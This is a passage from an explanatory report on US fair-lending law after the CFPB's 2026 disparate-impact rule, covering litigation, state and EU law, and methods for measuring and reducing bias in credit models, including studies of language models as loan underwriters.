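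The clearest evidence for disparate impact comes from the committee reports on the 1976 amendments. The Senate report that recommended *Griggs* as a guide also said that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The CFPB accepts that the reports support disparate impact but says they cannot make up for missing language in the statute. Some supporters of the rule also object that the reports came two years after Congress wrote the ban, but this objection is weak because Congress reenacted the whole statute in 1976 and extended it to race. Still, the CFPB is probably right that today's Supreme Court would give the reports much less weight than the text.

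Federal regulators then applied the effects test for nearly 50 years. Congress amended the Act several times without removing the test, and bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have required proof of intent failed. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance, this history shows that Congress accepted disparate-impact liability.

The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Inclusive Communities*, but the Fair Housing Act's history supported it more strongly. All nine federal appeals courts that had considered the question before Congress amended that Act had allowed disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two appeals courts have held that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them, with little analysis, and the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more have assumed it without deciding.

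The two sides also disagree about the Act's purpose. The CFPB worries that lenders will consider race to avoid statistical disparities, which would defeat the Act's aim and might be unconstitutional. The agency said its interpretation avoids the constitutional question, which it did not decide. Opponents say the agency gave no examples of lenders considering race for this reason, and that credit differs from university admissions because approving one borrower does not require rejecting another.

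The CFPB has the stronger argument from the text, although its opponents have the stronger one from history. Section 805(a) is the main obstacle to the CFPB's interpretation. Lawyers who advise lenders disagree on how secure the rule is. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency, while Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) says the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well agree.

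### What *Loper Bright* changes

Until 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to find the best interpretation themselves. The CFPB cites the decision as a reason to return to the statute's text, but under the same decision, courts have the final say on what that text means. One industry group supported deleting the effects test but opposed adding a sentence rejecting it, because the group thought courts should decide.

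The decision also means that opponents cannot treat the 1977 regulation as binding. However, *Loper Bright* allows judges to give some weight to an agency's interpretation, especially one issued around the time of the statute and unchanged since. By that test, the 1977 regulation should carry more weight than the 2026 rule.

Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. They have the best chance in the nine western states covered by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. That court held in *Miller v. American Express* (1982), a case about a widow whose card the company canceled after her husband died, that the Act does not require proof of intent to discriminate. The CFPB's rule cannot overturn this precedent, although the Supreme Court could.

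Even if courts reject the rule, borrowers face another obstacle, because the Act protects lenders that acted in good faith in conformity with an official CFPB regulation later found invalid. A lender sued over a loan refused in September 2026 could argue that it was following the rule then in force. The borrower might reply that the rule only declined to prohibit the lender's practice and did not approve it. Since borrowers have five years to sue, courts could still be hearing this dispute long after they decide whether the rule is valid.

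### The lawsuits against the rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance, another nonprofit and two firms that check lenders' models for discrimination sued the CFPB in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. The firms say lenders' demand for these checks has already fallen. The plaintiffs dispute the CFPB's reading of the Act and argue that the agency ignored evidence and did an inadequate cost-benefit analysis. They also argue that its acting director, Russell Vought, had no lawful authority to issue the rule.

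The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the parties asked Judge Beryl Howell to decide the case without a trial, and that their written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. The losing side will probably appeal.

A second case began in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. The National Urban League, a civil rights group, and an association of community development organizations are challenging the same three changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The National Consumer Law Center is one of the groups representing them. Because the cases are in two federal circuits, appeals courts could reach conflicting decisions, which would make Supreme Court review more likely.

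A win in either case would not necessarily revive disparate impact. A judge could strike down the rule because the CFPB followed the wrong procedure, without deciding what the Act means. The old wording would then return to Regulation B, but a lender could still argue in a later case that the Act does not support it. The judge could also strike down only part of the rule, since the CFPB wrote its provisions to stand separately.

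### The withdrawal of federal enforcement

The CFPB's rule is part of a wider policy. In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026) reports that the order told agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws that include such liability. The order also told the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state laws on disparate impact.

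Bank regulators acted before the CFPB. In July 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation removed it from its examination manual the following month. These changes also affected home loans, even though the Fair Housing Act still covers those loans.

The loss of these examinations matters because a rejected applicant sees only her own application, so few borrowers can detect a disparate impact on their own. An examiner can request thousands of applications.

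The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation under the Fair Housing Act. Repeal would remove HUD's rules for proving a claim but not the right to bring one, which the Supreme Court found in the statute in *Inclusive Communities*. Courts would have to rely on that decision and their own precedents. The National Consumer Law Center therefore advises borrowers' lawyers to keep bringing disparate-impact claims over home loans.

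### State law and the Earnest settlement

Every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, according to the National Consumer Law Center, but not all of these laws cover disparate impact. Those that do can apply to car loans and personal loans, where the federal claim is now in doubt.

New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may violate the state's fair-lending law. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed regulations on disparate impact that cover lending as well as jobs and housing.

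California's housing law covers practices with a discriminatory effect, including in home lending. But the California Supreme Court has held that the Unruh Civil Rights Act, the state's general ban on discrimination by businesses, usually requires proof of intent. A Californian with a disparate-impact claim over a car loan may therefore do better under the federal statute, since *Miller v. American Express* applies in California.

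In September 2026, 14 attorneys general, including those of Massachusetts, New York, California and Illinois, published *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. It states that unjustified disparate impacts remain unlawful and that neither the President nor federal agencies "can rewrite laws passed by Congress". The guidance creates no new rights, and it covers civil rights law in general rather than the details of each state's lending law. It is mainly a sign that these states intend to keep enforcing the law.

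State attorneys general can enforce state fair-lending laws against large banks as well as online lenders. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court held that they could sue national banks under these laws. But a state cannot inspect a national bank's records the way a federal examiner can, so it may have trouble finding a disparity.

Massachusetts has applied disparate impact to a lending model. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million to settle allegations that included one about an underwriting model. The attorney general alleged that the model used the cohort default rate of an applicant's college, the share of its former students who default on federal loans within a set period. This allegedly made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be rejected or offered worse terms.

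The college's default rate may well predict repayment, and a company could include it without thinking about race. Under the CFPB's interpretation, the federal Act would not prohibit that, but Massachusetts could still object to its effects.

The state also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, had trained them on inconsistent human decisions, and had automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. The settlement required the company to set up a system for testing and overseeing its models. Because Earnest settled, no court decided whether it was justified in using the college default rate or could have used a less discriminatory alternative.

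### Giving reasons for a refusal

The 2026 rule did not change lenders' duty to explain refusals. Under Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it rejects her, it must either give the principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so the lender cannot just say that she failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score.

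The official comments on Regulation B require the reasons a lender gives to describe the factors it actually considered. A lender must disclose a factor even if the applicant would not see how it relates to repaying a loan, but does not have to explain why the factor counted against her. The comments suggest that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

These rules are harder to apply to machine-learning models than to scorecards. Suppose a machine-learning model estimates a 10% risk of default for a typical approved applicant. A nearly full credit card alone would raise the estimate to 11%, and four recently opened accounts alone to 12%. For an applicant with both, the model estimates a 25% risk, and the lender rejects her.

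Her risk is 15 percentage points above the typical applicant's, but how much of that each of the two causes accounts for depends on which the lender counts first. If the lender counts the card first, the card accounts for 1 point and the new accounts for 14. If it counts the new accounts first, they account for 2 points and the card for 13. A common method, called Shapley values, averages the results over every possible order, which gives 7 points for the card and 8 for the new accounts.

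A lender whose model has two inputs can report both, but if the model has hundreds, the four reasons the applicant sees may depend on how the lender selects them and whom it treats as a typical applicant. Regulation B's comments let a lender using a scorecard compare her either with all applicants or with those who only just passed, and they accept other methods that give similar results. Two lenders could therefore give different reasons for the same decision and both comply with the law.

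The CFPB published guidance on complex models in 2022 and 2023. It said a lender could not use a model so opaque that the lender was unable to give accurate reasons for its decisions. It also said a lender should not pick the closest reason on the regulation's sample form if it was not the real one. For example, a lender that penalized someone for particular purchases would probably have to say more than "purchasing history". The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on this guidance.

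A statement of reasons can help an applicant correct an error in her credit file or find out that the lender considered something unexpected, such as her college, which could help her identify a specific practice to challenge. But the notice covers only her own application, so it cannot show a disparate impact. The duty to give reasons also doesn't help much with prices. If a lender offers a loan at a higher rate than the applicant asked for and she accepts, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not require the lender to explain the difference.

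### How EU law differs

EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, its closest equivalent to disparate impact. Under the directives on race and sex that apply to services such as lending, a neutral practice is unlawful, regardless of intent, if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The EU has no equivalent directive on age discrimination in lending, but some member states prohibit it.

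The EU also regulates the models directly. Its AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers must examine their training data for possible bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Before using a system, lenders must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The Act, adopted in 2024, originally set the high-risk rules to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems until December 2, 2027 at the latest.

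The other main restriction comes from data-protection law, which generally gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied this right to SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company, after a lender refused a woman a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

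Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human review and contest the result. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to learn the main reasons for the decision, but it does not give her the right to contest it or have a person review it.

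## How unfairness in a credit model is measured

An auditor can look for unfairness by comparing, across groups, how often a lender approves applicants, how many good payers it turns away, how accurate its predictions are, how many borrowers default, or how much it earns from them. These comparisons can give opposite results even when the lender applies one standard to everyone.

Suppose a lender rejects anyone whose risk of default is above 25%, and its model estimates every applicant's risk correctly. Two groups of 1,000 people apply:

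| Risk of default | Group A | Group B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 0 | Approve |
| 15% | 400 | 300 | Approve |
| 23% | 0 | 300 | Approve |
| 40% | 200 | 400 | Reject |

An auditor would find the following:

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 80% | 60% |
| Approval rate among people who would repay | 86% | 67% |
| Default rate of people rated a 15% risk | 15% | 15% |
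| Default rate among approved borrowers | 10% | 19% |

The lender seems too strict with group B if judged by approval rates, but too lenient if judged by default rates. The predictions are equally accurate for both groups.

### Approval rates

Researchers call equal approval rates across groups demographic parity. The adverse impact ratio expresses one group's approval rate as a fraction of the other's, here 0.75. Neither measure needs repayment data, so both cover rejected applicants too.

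Comparing approval rates can mislead because it ignores risk. Group B has a lower approval rate here only because more of its members are high-risk. The lender could equalize the rates by approving 800 people from group B by lottery, but that would help neither the lender nor the good payers who weren't picked.

The result also depends on the cutoff. If the lender lowered its limit from 25% to 20%, group B's approval rate would fall to 30% and the ratio to 0.38, even though the model's predictions were the same. Atif and Giudici (2026) therefore argue in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* that such measures assess a model and a decision rule together.

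Approval rates also don't show how far rejected applicants are from getting a loan. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) gives the example of two rejected applicants, one who would need $200 more income to be approved and one who would need $400 more. In the paper's mortgage data, rejected women were further from approval than rejected men, even when the model met the standard fairness measures.

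### Approval rates among people who would repay

A measure called equal opportunity compares approval rates between groups, but only among people who would repay. Atif and Giudici report that Kozodoi and colleagues (2022) considered measures of this type especially relevant to lending, because rejecting a good customer and lending to a bad one have different costs.

In the example, 840 people in group A would repay, and the lender approves 720 of them. In group B, 726 would repay, and the lender approves 486 of them. The other 240 are among the 400 people in group B with a 40% risk of default, and the lender cannot tell them from the 160 who would default.

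A gap in equal opportunity can therefore reflect a lack of information rather than a stricter standard. To close it without better information, the lender would have to approve about 227 of the group B applicants with a 40% risk of default, and about 91 of them would default. If the lender charged 30% interest, had costs of 8% and recovered 40% of the principal on defaulted loans, it would lose an average of $140 per $1,000 loan to these applicants.

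Repayment records also leave out the good payers whom the lender turned away, who are the people this measure is meant to count.

### Calibration by group

A credit model is calibrated by group if its predicted risks match the actual default rates in each group. If, among borrowers rated a 15% risk, 15% of group A and 20% of group B default, the model underestimates the risk of those in group B. A lender that prices by risk will then charge them too little.

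But a calibrated model can still be unfair. Suppose the lender assigned Group B's average risk of 27.4% to all 1,000 members because their credit files were too thin to tell them apart. The predictions would be perfectly calibrated, since 27.4% of the group would default. But the lender would reject all of them, including the 600 it approved with the better model. An auditor should therefore also check how well the model separates borrowers who will repay from those who will default within each group.

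### Default rates and the problem of averages

An auditor with repayment records might compare the groups' default rates among approved borrowers. If a lender holds one group to a stricter standard, only that group's safest members get loans, and they should default less often than other borrowers. By this reasoning, the lender in the example favors group B, because 19% of its borrowers default, compared with 10% of group A's.

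The same 25% limit on default risk applies to everyone. Half of group A's approved borrowers have a 5% risk and half have a 15% risk, which averages 10%. Half of group B's have a 15% risk and half have a 23% risk, which averages 19%. The limit caps the risk of each approved borrower, but a group's default rate also depends on how many of its borrowers are far below the limit. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality.

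Comparing default rates can even hide discrimination. If the lender lowered the risk limit to 20% for group B alone, it would approve only the 300 people with a 15% risk. Group B's default rate would fall to 15%, still above group A's 10%. The comparison would still suggest that the lender favored group B, even though the lender was now rejecting 300 people in that group whom it would have approved in group A.

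Some of these conflicts are unavoidable. Let a be the share of a group that the lender approves, d the default rate among those it approves, b the share of the whole group that would repay, and t the share of those good payers that it approves. The borrowers who get loans and repay can be counted in two ways, so

a(1 − d) = bt.

In the example, b is 84% for group A and 72.6% for group B. As long as b differs, a lender that makes loans to both groups cannot give them the same approval rate, the same default rate and the same chance of approval for good payers all at once.

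### The profit test

The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing profits instead. A lender biased against a group will lend to its members only if it expects to earn more from them than it requires from other borrowers. Unusually high profits from one group are therefore a sign that the lender is overcharging that group.

This avoids the problem of averages if the lender prices each loan to earn the same expected return. Suppose it wants an expected profit of $50 on each one-year loan of $1,000, with the same costs and recovery as before. It charges 16.8% to people with a 5% risk of default, 25.9% to those with a 15% risk and 34.8% to those with a 23% risk. Group B still defaults more often and pays more, but the lender earns an average of $50 a loan from each group. If it raised the rate to 30% for the group B borrowers with a 15% risk, it would earn an average of $85 on their loans, and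 its average profit from group B would rise to $67.50 a loan.

If the lender instead charged everyone 30%, it would earn an average of $130 a loan from group A and $49 from group B, because safer borrowers would be more profitable. The averages would again be misleading, and the test would wrongly indicate that the lender favored group B.

Competition should push a lender toward equal returns, because a borrower who is worth $85 to one lender can go to another that will accept $50. Where competition is weak, a lender can earn more from people with few other offers. Coots and colleagues don't regard this as a flaw in the test, because such pricing is one of the things they want it to detect.

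The test also assumes that lenders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average return. A risk-averse lender wants a higher return from riskier borrowers, so it may earn more from a riskier group without discriminating.

Even when these assumptions hold, equal profits don't rule out disparate treatment. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) object that the test detects prejudice, not every use of race. A lender would pass if it included race in its model because doing so improved the predictions, and priced loans accordingly. A lender would also pass if it refused loans to randomly chosen minority applicants and charged the rest a fair price.

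### An audit of 79,251 personal loans

Coots and colleagues applied the profit test to 79,251 three-year loans that the online lender in their study made in 2019. They measured profit as the internal rate of return, which is the annual discount rate at which the present value of a group's repayments equals the amount lent.

| Borrowers | Default rate | Average annual percentage rate | Lender's annual return |
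|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3–8.8% |
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |

Black borrowers and men got loans that were relatively cheap for their risk. Women defaulted less often than men but paid almost the same. The figures for Hispanic borrowers show why comparing profits is useful. These borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers but also paid more, and the lender earned a similar return from both groups.

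Risk aversion doesn't explain the gaps. The lender targets higher returns when risk is higher, and its targets were among the highest for Black borrowers and men, so it should have earned more from them, not less.

The gaps might also have arisen because Black borrowers and men shopped around more and accepted only good offers. To check, the researchers used 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested. The gaps remained, although the estimate had to extrapolate from people who took loans to people who did not.

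The best explanation is miscalibration. The lender withheld its own risk score, so the researchers trained a model on the same inputs, without race or sex. Its risk predictions were accurate for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men, but too low for Black borrowers and slightly too high for women. The lender's model could differ, but its prices are consistent with the same pattern. Among people charged the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

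A model can make such errors even if its builders designed it without bias. Suppose that one in ten people with a certain credit file belongs to a group with a 14% risk of default, and the rest have an 11% risk. A model that cannot distinguish the two groups will estimate the risk at 11.3% for all of them. That is 2.7 percentage points too low for the smaller group and 0.3 points too high for everyone else.

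It is unclear why people with similar files differ in risk. Coots and colleagues suggest that this may be because some borrowers have fewer friends and relatives who can help them through a bad month. They did not test this, and they say there could be many other reasons.

When the researchers added estimated race and sex to their model, its predictions became accurate for every group. Overall accuracy rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. A lender that monitored only overall accuracy would therefore have missed that the original model was inaccurate for some groups.

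The researchers predicted that the correction would raise approval rates by about 1.5 percentage points for women but lower them by about 3 points for Black borrowers, whose interest rates would also rise by 0.8 points. The correction would also be disparate treatment. A permitted input might capture the same differences in risk, but nobody knows which one, or whether a lender could collect it.

All of these results depend on estimates of the borrowers' race and sex. The lender estimated the probability that each borrower belonged to each racial group, and someone with a 60% chance of being Black counted as 0.6 of a Black borrower. The results were similar when the researchers put each borrower in the most likely group. But the lender could not estimate race for 15% of borrowers or sex for 17%. Wrong estimates tend to mix the groups together, so the true gaps could be larger than the measured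 ones.

The audit covers one lender and tests its prices but not its approvals, but the researchers cite similar findings from other studies. Bakker and colleagues (2025) found that credit scores underestimate the risk of Black borrowers, and Liu and Liang (2025) found that, among subprime borrowers, scores overestimate the risk of women.

### Who gains from a more flexible model

Researchers had earlier studied how different groups fare when lenders replace a simple model with a more flexible one. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than other borrowers to gain from the switch to machine learning. In a simulated market, machine learning also widened the differences in interest rates between groups.

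This could happen in two ways. The flexible model might combine permitted inputs to infer a borrower's race, or it might fit the relationship between those inputs and default more closely. Fuster and colleagues attribute most of it to the closer fit, so a lender could remove every proxy for race and still see much of the effect.

For example, suppose a simple model gives everyone with a score of 620 a 20% risk of default. A better model finds that half of them have a 10% risk and half have a 30% risk. If 60% of group A but only 40% of group B are in the safer half, a larger share of group A will get a cheaper loan. The new predictions are more accurate for both groups, but they leave anyone whose risk the old model underestimated worse off. This is how *Credit Scores* could find that machine learning improved predictions most for minority borrowers, while *Predictably Unequal?* found that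 they were less likely to benefit.

Bhutta and colleagues read *Predictably Unequal?* as showing that better models could slightly reduce racial gaps in denials while widening the gaps in interest rates. But according to Atif and Giudici, Bono and colleagues (2021) found that machine learning made predictions more accurate in a large UK credit dataset without systematically making them less fair.

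### Human and automated mortgage decisions

Bhutta and colleagues studied nearly nine million mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders had run each one through an automated system belonging to Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration. These systems may not consider race or neighborhood. A lender's underwriter then made the final decision and could disagree with the system.

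Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. The study estimates the gap before adjustment at 9 percentage points (the rounded denial rates differ by 10). Accounting for the automated recommendation reduced the gap to 4.3 points. Adding credit score, debt relative to income, loan size relative to the home's value and other factors reduced it to 2 points. A comparable study of the early 1990s, by Munnell and colleagues (1996), found an unexplained gap of about 8 points.

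Some of the remaining 2 points probably reflects risks missing from the data, such as how much cash an applicant had in reserve. The automated systems, which had no access to applicants' race, were still 1.5 points less likely to recommend Black applicants than white applicants who looked the same in the data. The unexplained gap was larger at lenders with stricter standards and close to zero at the least strict. For Black applicants it was widest at low credit scores, where the missing risks also seemed to matter most.

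Even if lenders had followed the automated systems' recommendations in every case, the difference in denial rates would still have been about 9 percentage points, partly because Black applicants' average credit score was about 40 points lower. The study tests only for disparate treatment and does not assess whether each requirement was justified. Bhutta and colleagues acknowledge that earlier discrimination, for example in employment, may have contributed to the differences in risk.

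*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, which also uses mortgage records, is less reassuring. It found that minority borrowers had less access to loans than otherwise identical white borrowers, even when dealing with the same loan officer. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost. As in any such comparison, the borrowers are identical only in the characteristics recorded in the data.

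Comparing applicants with the same recorded risk is a sensible way to check human decisions, but not those of a fully automated model that excludes race. Coots and colleagues point out that an auditor who accounted for all of the model's inputs would always find no racial gap, because people with identical files get identical answers even if the model is badly miscalibrated.

### Language models as loan underwriters

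Some of the newest studies test large language models, general-purpose systems trained on huge amounts of text, such as those behind ChatGPT. Lenders do not normally let these models decide on loans. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) note in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* that they usually predict credit risk less well than models built for tables of financial data. But lenders might use them to extract information from documents, and the same biases could affect that work. Researchers test for bias by giving a model two applications that differ only in a detail suggesting the applicant's race.

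Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real mortgage applications and assigned each a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. When the application stated the applicant's race, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for identical white ones, and recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. For applicants with a score of about 654, the gaps were 13.3 points in approvals and 0.47 points in interest rates.

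The gaps were much smaller when only the applicant's name suggested race, at 1.3 points in approvals and 0.10 points in interest. The researchers also gave the model data on real loans, including the borrowers' actual race. It again recommended higher rates for Black borrowers, although they had fallen behind on their payments no more often than white borrowers.

In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) tested five models whose weights anyone can download. When given only race and a credit score, one of them, Mistral, recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, mostly at scores below 600. But at low scores it was also more confident about approving Black applicants, so an audit of approvals alone would have suggested the opposite bias.

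Tripathy and Buckmann created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that included a credit score and differed only in the applicant's name. Google's Gemma 3 approved 27.27% of the applicants with typically white names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. Two other models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, also treated the groups alike. All three models still encoded the difference between the groups internally.

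Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues reached a very different result in *Hidden in the Reasons* (November 2026). They took 8,373 applications that real lenders had denied, all from neighborhoods with large minority populations, and made a copy of each one set in a mostly white neighborhood of the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. The models received the neighborhood's minority share but not the applicant's race. Llama 3.1 8B denied the minority-neighborhood version more often in every state and for every group tested. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for mostly Hispanic neighborhoods in New York.

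| Experiment | Sign of race | Credit score given | Gap in approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | Stated | Yes | 8.5 points |
| Bowen and colleagues | Name | Yes | 1.3 points |
| Tripathy and Buckmann | Name | Yes | 0.1 points, consistent with chance |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Neighborhood's minority share | No | 0.6 to 12 points on average, depending on the model |

Agarwal and colleagues also compared the models' reasons for denials. Mistral denied the two versions almost equally often, but when it denied both, it listed more reasons for the minority-neighborhood one. For mostly Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, it listed "Other" as a reason in 51.3% of these denials, compared with 7.7% for the white-neighborhood versions. That reason is of little use to a rejected applicant and may not be specific enough for Regulation B. A version of Llama adapted for finance cited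 credit history more often for some minority neighborhoods, although the applications didn't include any.

Telling a model to be fair had mixed effects. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" eliminated its gap in approvals and reduced its gap in interest rates by about 60%. Agarwal and colleagues found that telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the neighborhood reduced its average gap from 12 points to 5.6, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner increased the gap to 14.1.

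### Why the findings differ

Llama 3.1 8B showed no bias in one of these experiments and the largest gap in another. One likely reason is that Tripathy and Buckmann gave it each applicant's credit score and Agarwal and colleagues did not. With so little information about the applicant, the model may have relied more on the neighborhood, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. A stated minority share is also a clearer signal than a name. Agarwal and colleagues also did not use the prompt format the models were trained on, which may have weakened the instructions to be fair.

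Bowen and colleagues tested commercial models from April 2024 or earlier, and *Hidden in the Reasons* tested small models, so neither experiment can show how the leading models of late 2026 would behave.

The audit of personal loans measured something different from the language-model experiments, so its finding that Black borrowers got relatively favorable prices does not necessarily contradict their results. The online lender's model did not receive race as an input, so it would have given identical applications the same answer and shown no gap in a test like the one by Bowen and colleagues. Its errors arose because people with similar files repaid at different rates. GPT-4 Turbo gave different answers to applications that were identical except for race, which is closer to disparate treatment. A lender could prevent this by withholding race from the language model, but the model's risk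 estimates might still be too high for one group and too low for another.

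## Less discriminatory alternatives to a credit model

Two models can predict default equally well but approve different people. Suppose a lender can fund 50 more loans and has 100 applicants near its cutoff. Half have short credit histories and steady incomes, half have long histories and heavy card debts, and 20% of each half would default. A model that approves the first half is as accurate and as profitable as one that approves the second. If most of the applicants with short histories belong to a protected group, the first model produces a smaller disparity.

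Different models can be about equally accurate yet make different predictions, which researchers call model multiplicity. This matters for the third step of a disparate-impact claim, in which the claimant has to find a less discriminatory alternative. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that nearly every algorithm with a disparate impact has such an alternative, and argues that companies should have a duty to look for it.

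Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, give a mathematical reason to expect that less discriminatory models exist. In its simplest form, their measure of a model's usefulness is the share of good payers it approves minus the share of defaulters it approves. A perfect model scores 1, but its approval rates differ between groups by as much as the groups' repayment rates do. Suppose 800 of 1,000 people in group 1 would repay, and 700 of 1,000 in group 2. Rejecting 100 of the 1,500 good payers, all from group 1, closes the gap with the smallest possible drop in score, to 0.93. Any model that scores less than that has, in principle, an equally useful alternative with no gap.

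Real credit models score far lower. A lending specialist interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) used 0.5 as an example. But the proof assumes a lender that already knows who will repay, so it does not show that a lender could find the alternative by training a model on credit files.

### How a lender searches

The lender first chooses a measure of disparity and decides how much accuracy or profit it would give up to reduce the disparity. The measure is usually the adverse impact ratio for approvals, and for interest rates it is often the difference between two groups' average rates divided by the standard deviation of all rates. The lender should set the limit on lost accuracy or profit before seeing the results, because otherwise it can choose a limit that rules out every alternative.

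It then builds candidate models. The oldest method, drop-one analysis, removes one input at a time and retrains the model. This can fail because the retrained model can draw much the same information from correlated inputs. Atif and Giudici report that Hurlin and colleagues (2026) found that dropping an input and retraining did not necessarily restore fairness and could make the model much less accurate. Neutralizing the input's effect without retraining sometimes worked better.

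According to *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2019), adding or dropping inputs was the only option with traditional statistical models. A lender using machine learning can also change the model's settings, such as the number and depth of its decision trees, or give some past loans more weight in training. Or it can penalize disparity directly, by training the model to minimize

prediction error + λ × disparity.

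Setting λ to zero gives the ordinary model, and raising it reduces the disparity but allows more error. A variant called adversarial debiasing trains a second model to detect disparities in the first model's predictions, and penalizes the first when the second succeeds.

The lender plots each candidate model's profit against its adverse impact ratio and discards any model that another beats on both. The rest form a frontier, along which a better ratio always means less profit. After choosing a model from the frontier, the lender checks that it does not create a new disparity for another group, then retests it on data not used in the search. The retest is needed because the model with the smallest disparity among 100 candidates probably did well partly by chance.

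Few lenders seem to search this thoroughly. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Most of those who described their methods relied mainly on drop-one analysis, but a few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest one within 1% or 2% of the best performance. A former regulator said several companies would accept no loss of performance. Some interviewees thought this inconsistent, because the same companies let a model's accuracy slip by several percent before retraining it.

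### Three candidate models

Suppose 10,000 people from each of two groups apply for one-year loans of $1,000, and the lender has money for 10,000 loans. It charges 30% interest, has costs of 8% and recovers 40% of the principal on defaulted loans, so it earns $220 from each borrower who repays and loses $680 on each who defaults. Its search produces two alternatives to its current model, A:

| Model | Approved, group 1 | Approved, group 2 | Adverse impact ratio | Defaults | Profit |
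|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 4,000 | 0.67 | 1,400 | $940,000 |
| B | 5,550 | 4,450 | 0.80 | 1,430 | $913,000 |
| C | 5,250 | 4,750 | 0.90 | 1,600 | $760,000 |

Whether the lender has to replace A depends on how well an alternative must serve the lender's need. Some courts have required an "equally effective" alternative. If that means identical profit, the lender can keep A. Under the comment on Regulation B that the CFPB withdrew in 2026, the test was whether the need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by other means. That test would favor B, which costs the lender only $2.70 a loan. The Department of Housing and Urban Development deliberately left "equally effective" out of its 2013 rule on the Fair Housing Act, which requires only that another practice could serve the lender's interests. A claimant could argue that even C meets this standard, because it is still profitable.

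Alternative B is the strongest candidate because it removes much of the disparity while reducing profit by about 3%, compared with 19% for C. But in 2022 the lawyers monitoring Upstart knew of no court decision on a directly comparable choice.

### The dispute over Upstart's model

The best public record of a search for a less discriminatory model concerns Upstart. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns about the company's use of education data. The three agreed to appoint a law firm, Relman Colfax, as independent monitor. Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores to grouping them by their graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the income figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial minority had the same average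 ranking as other colleges.

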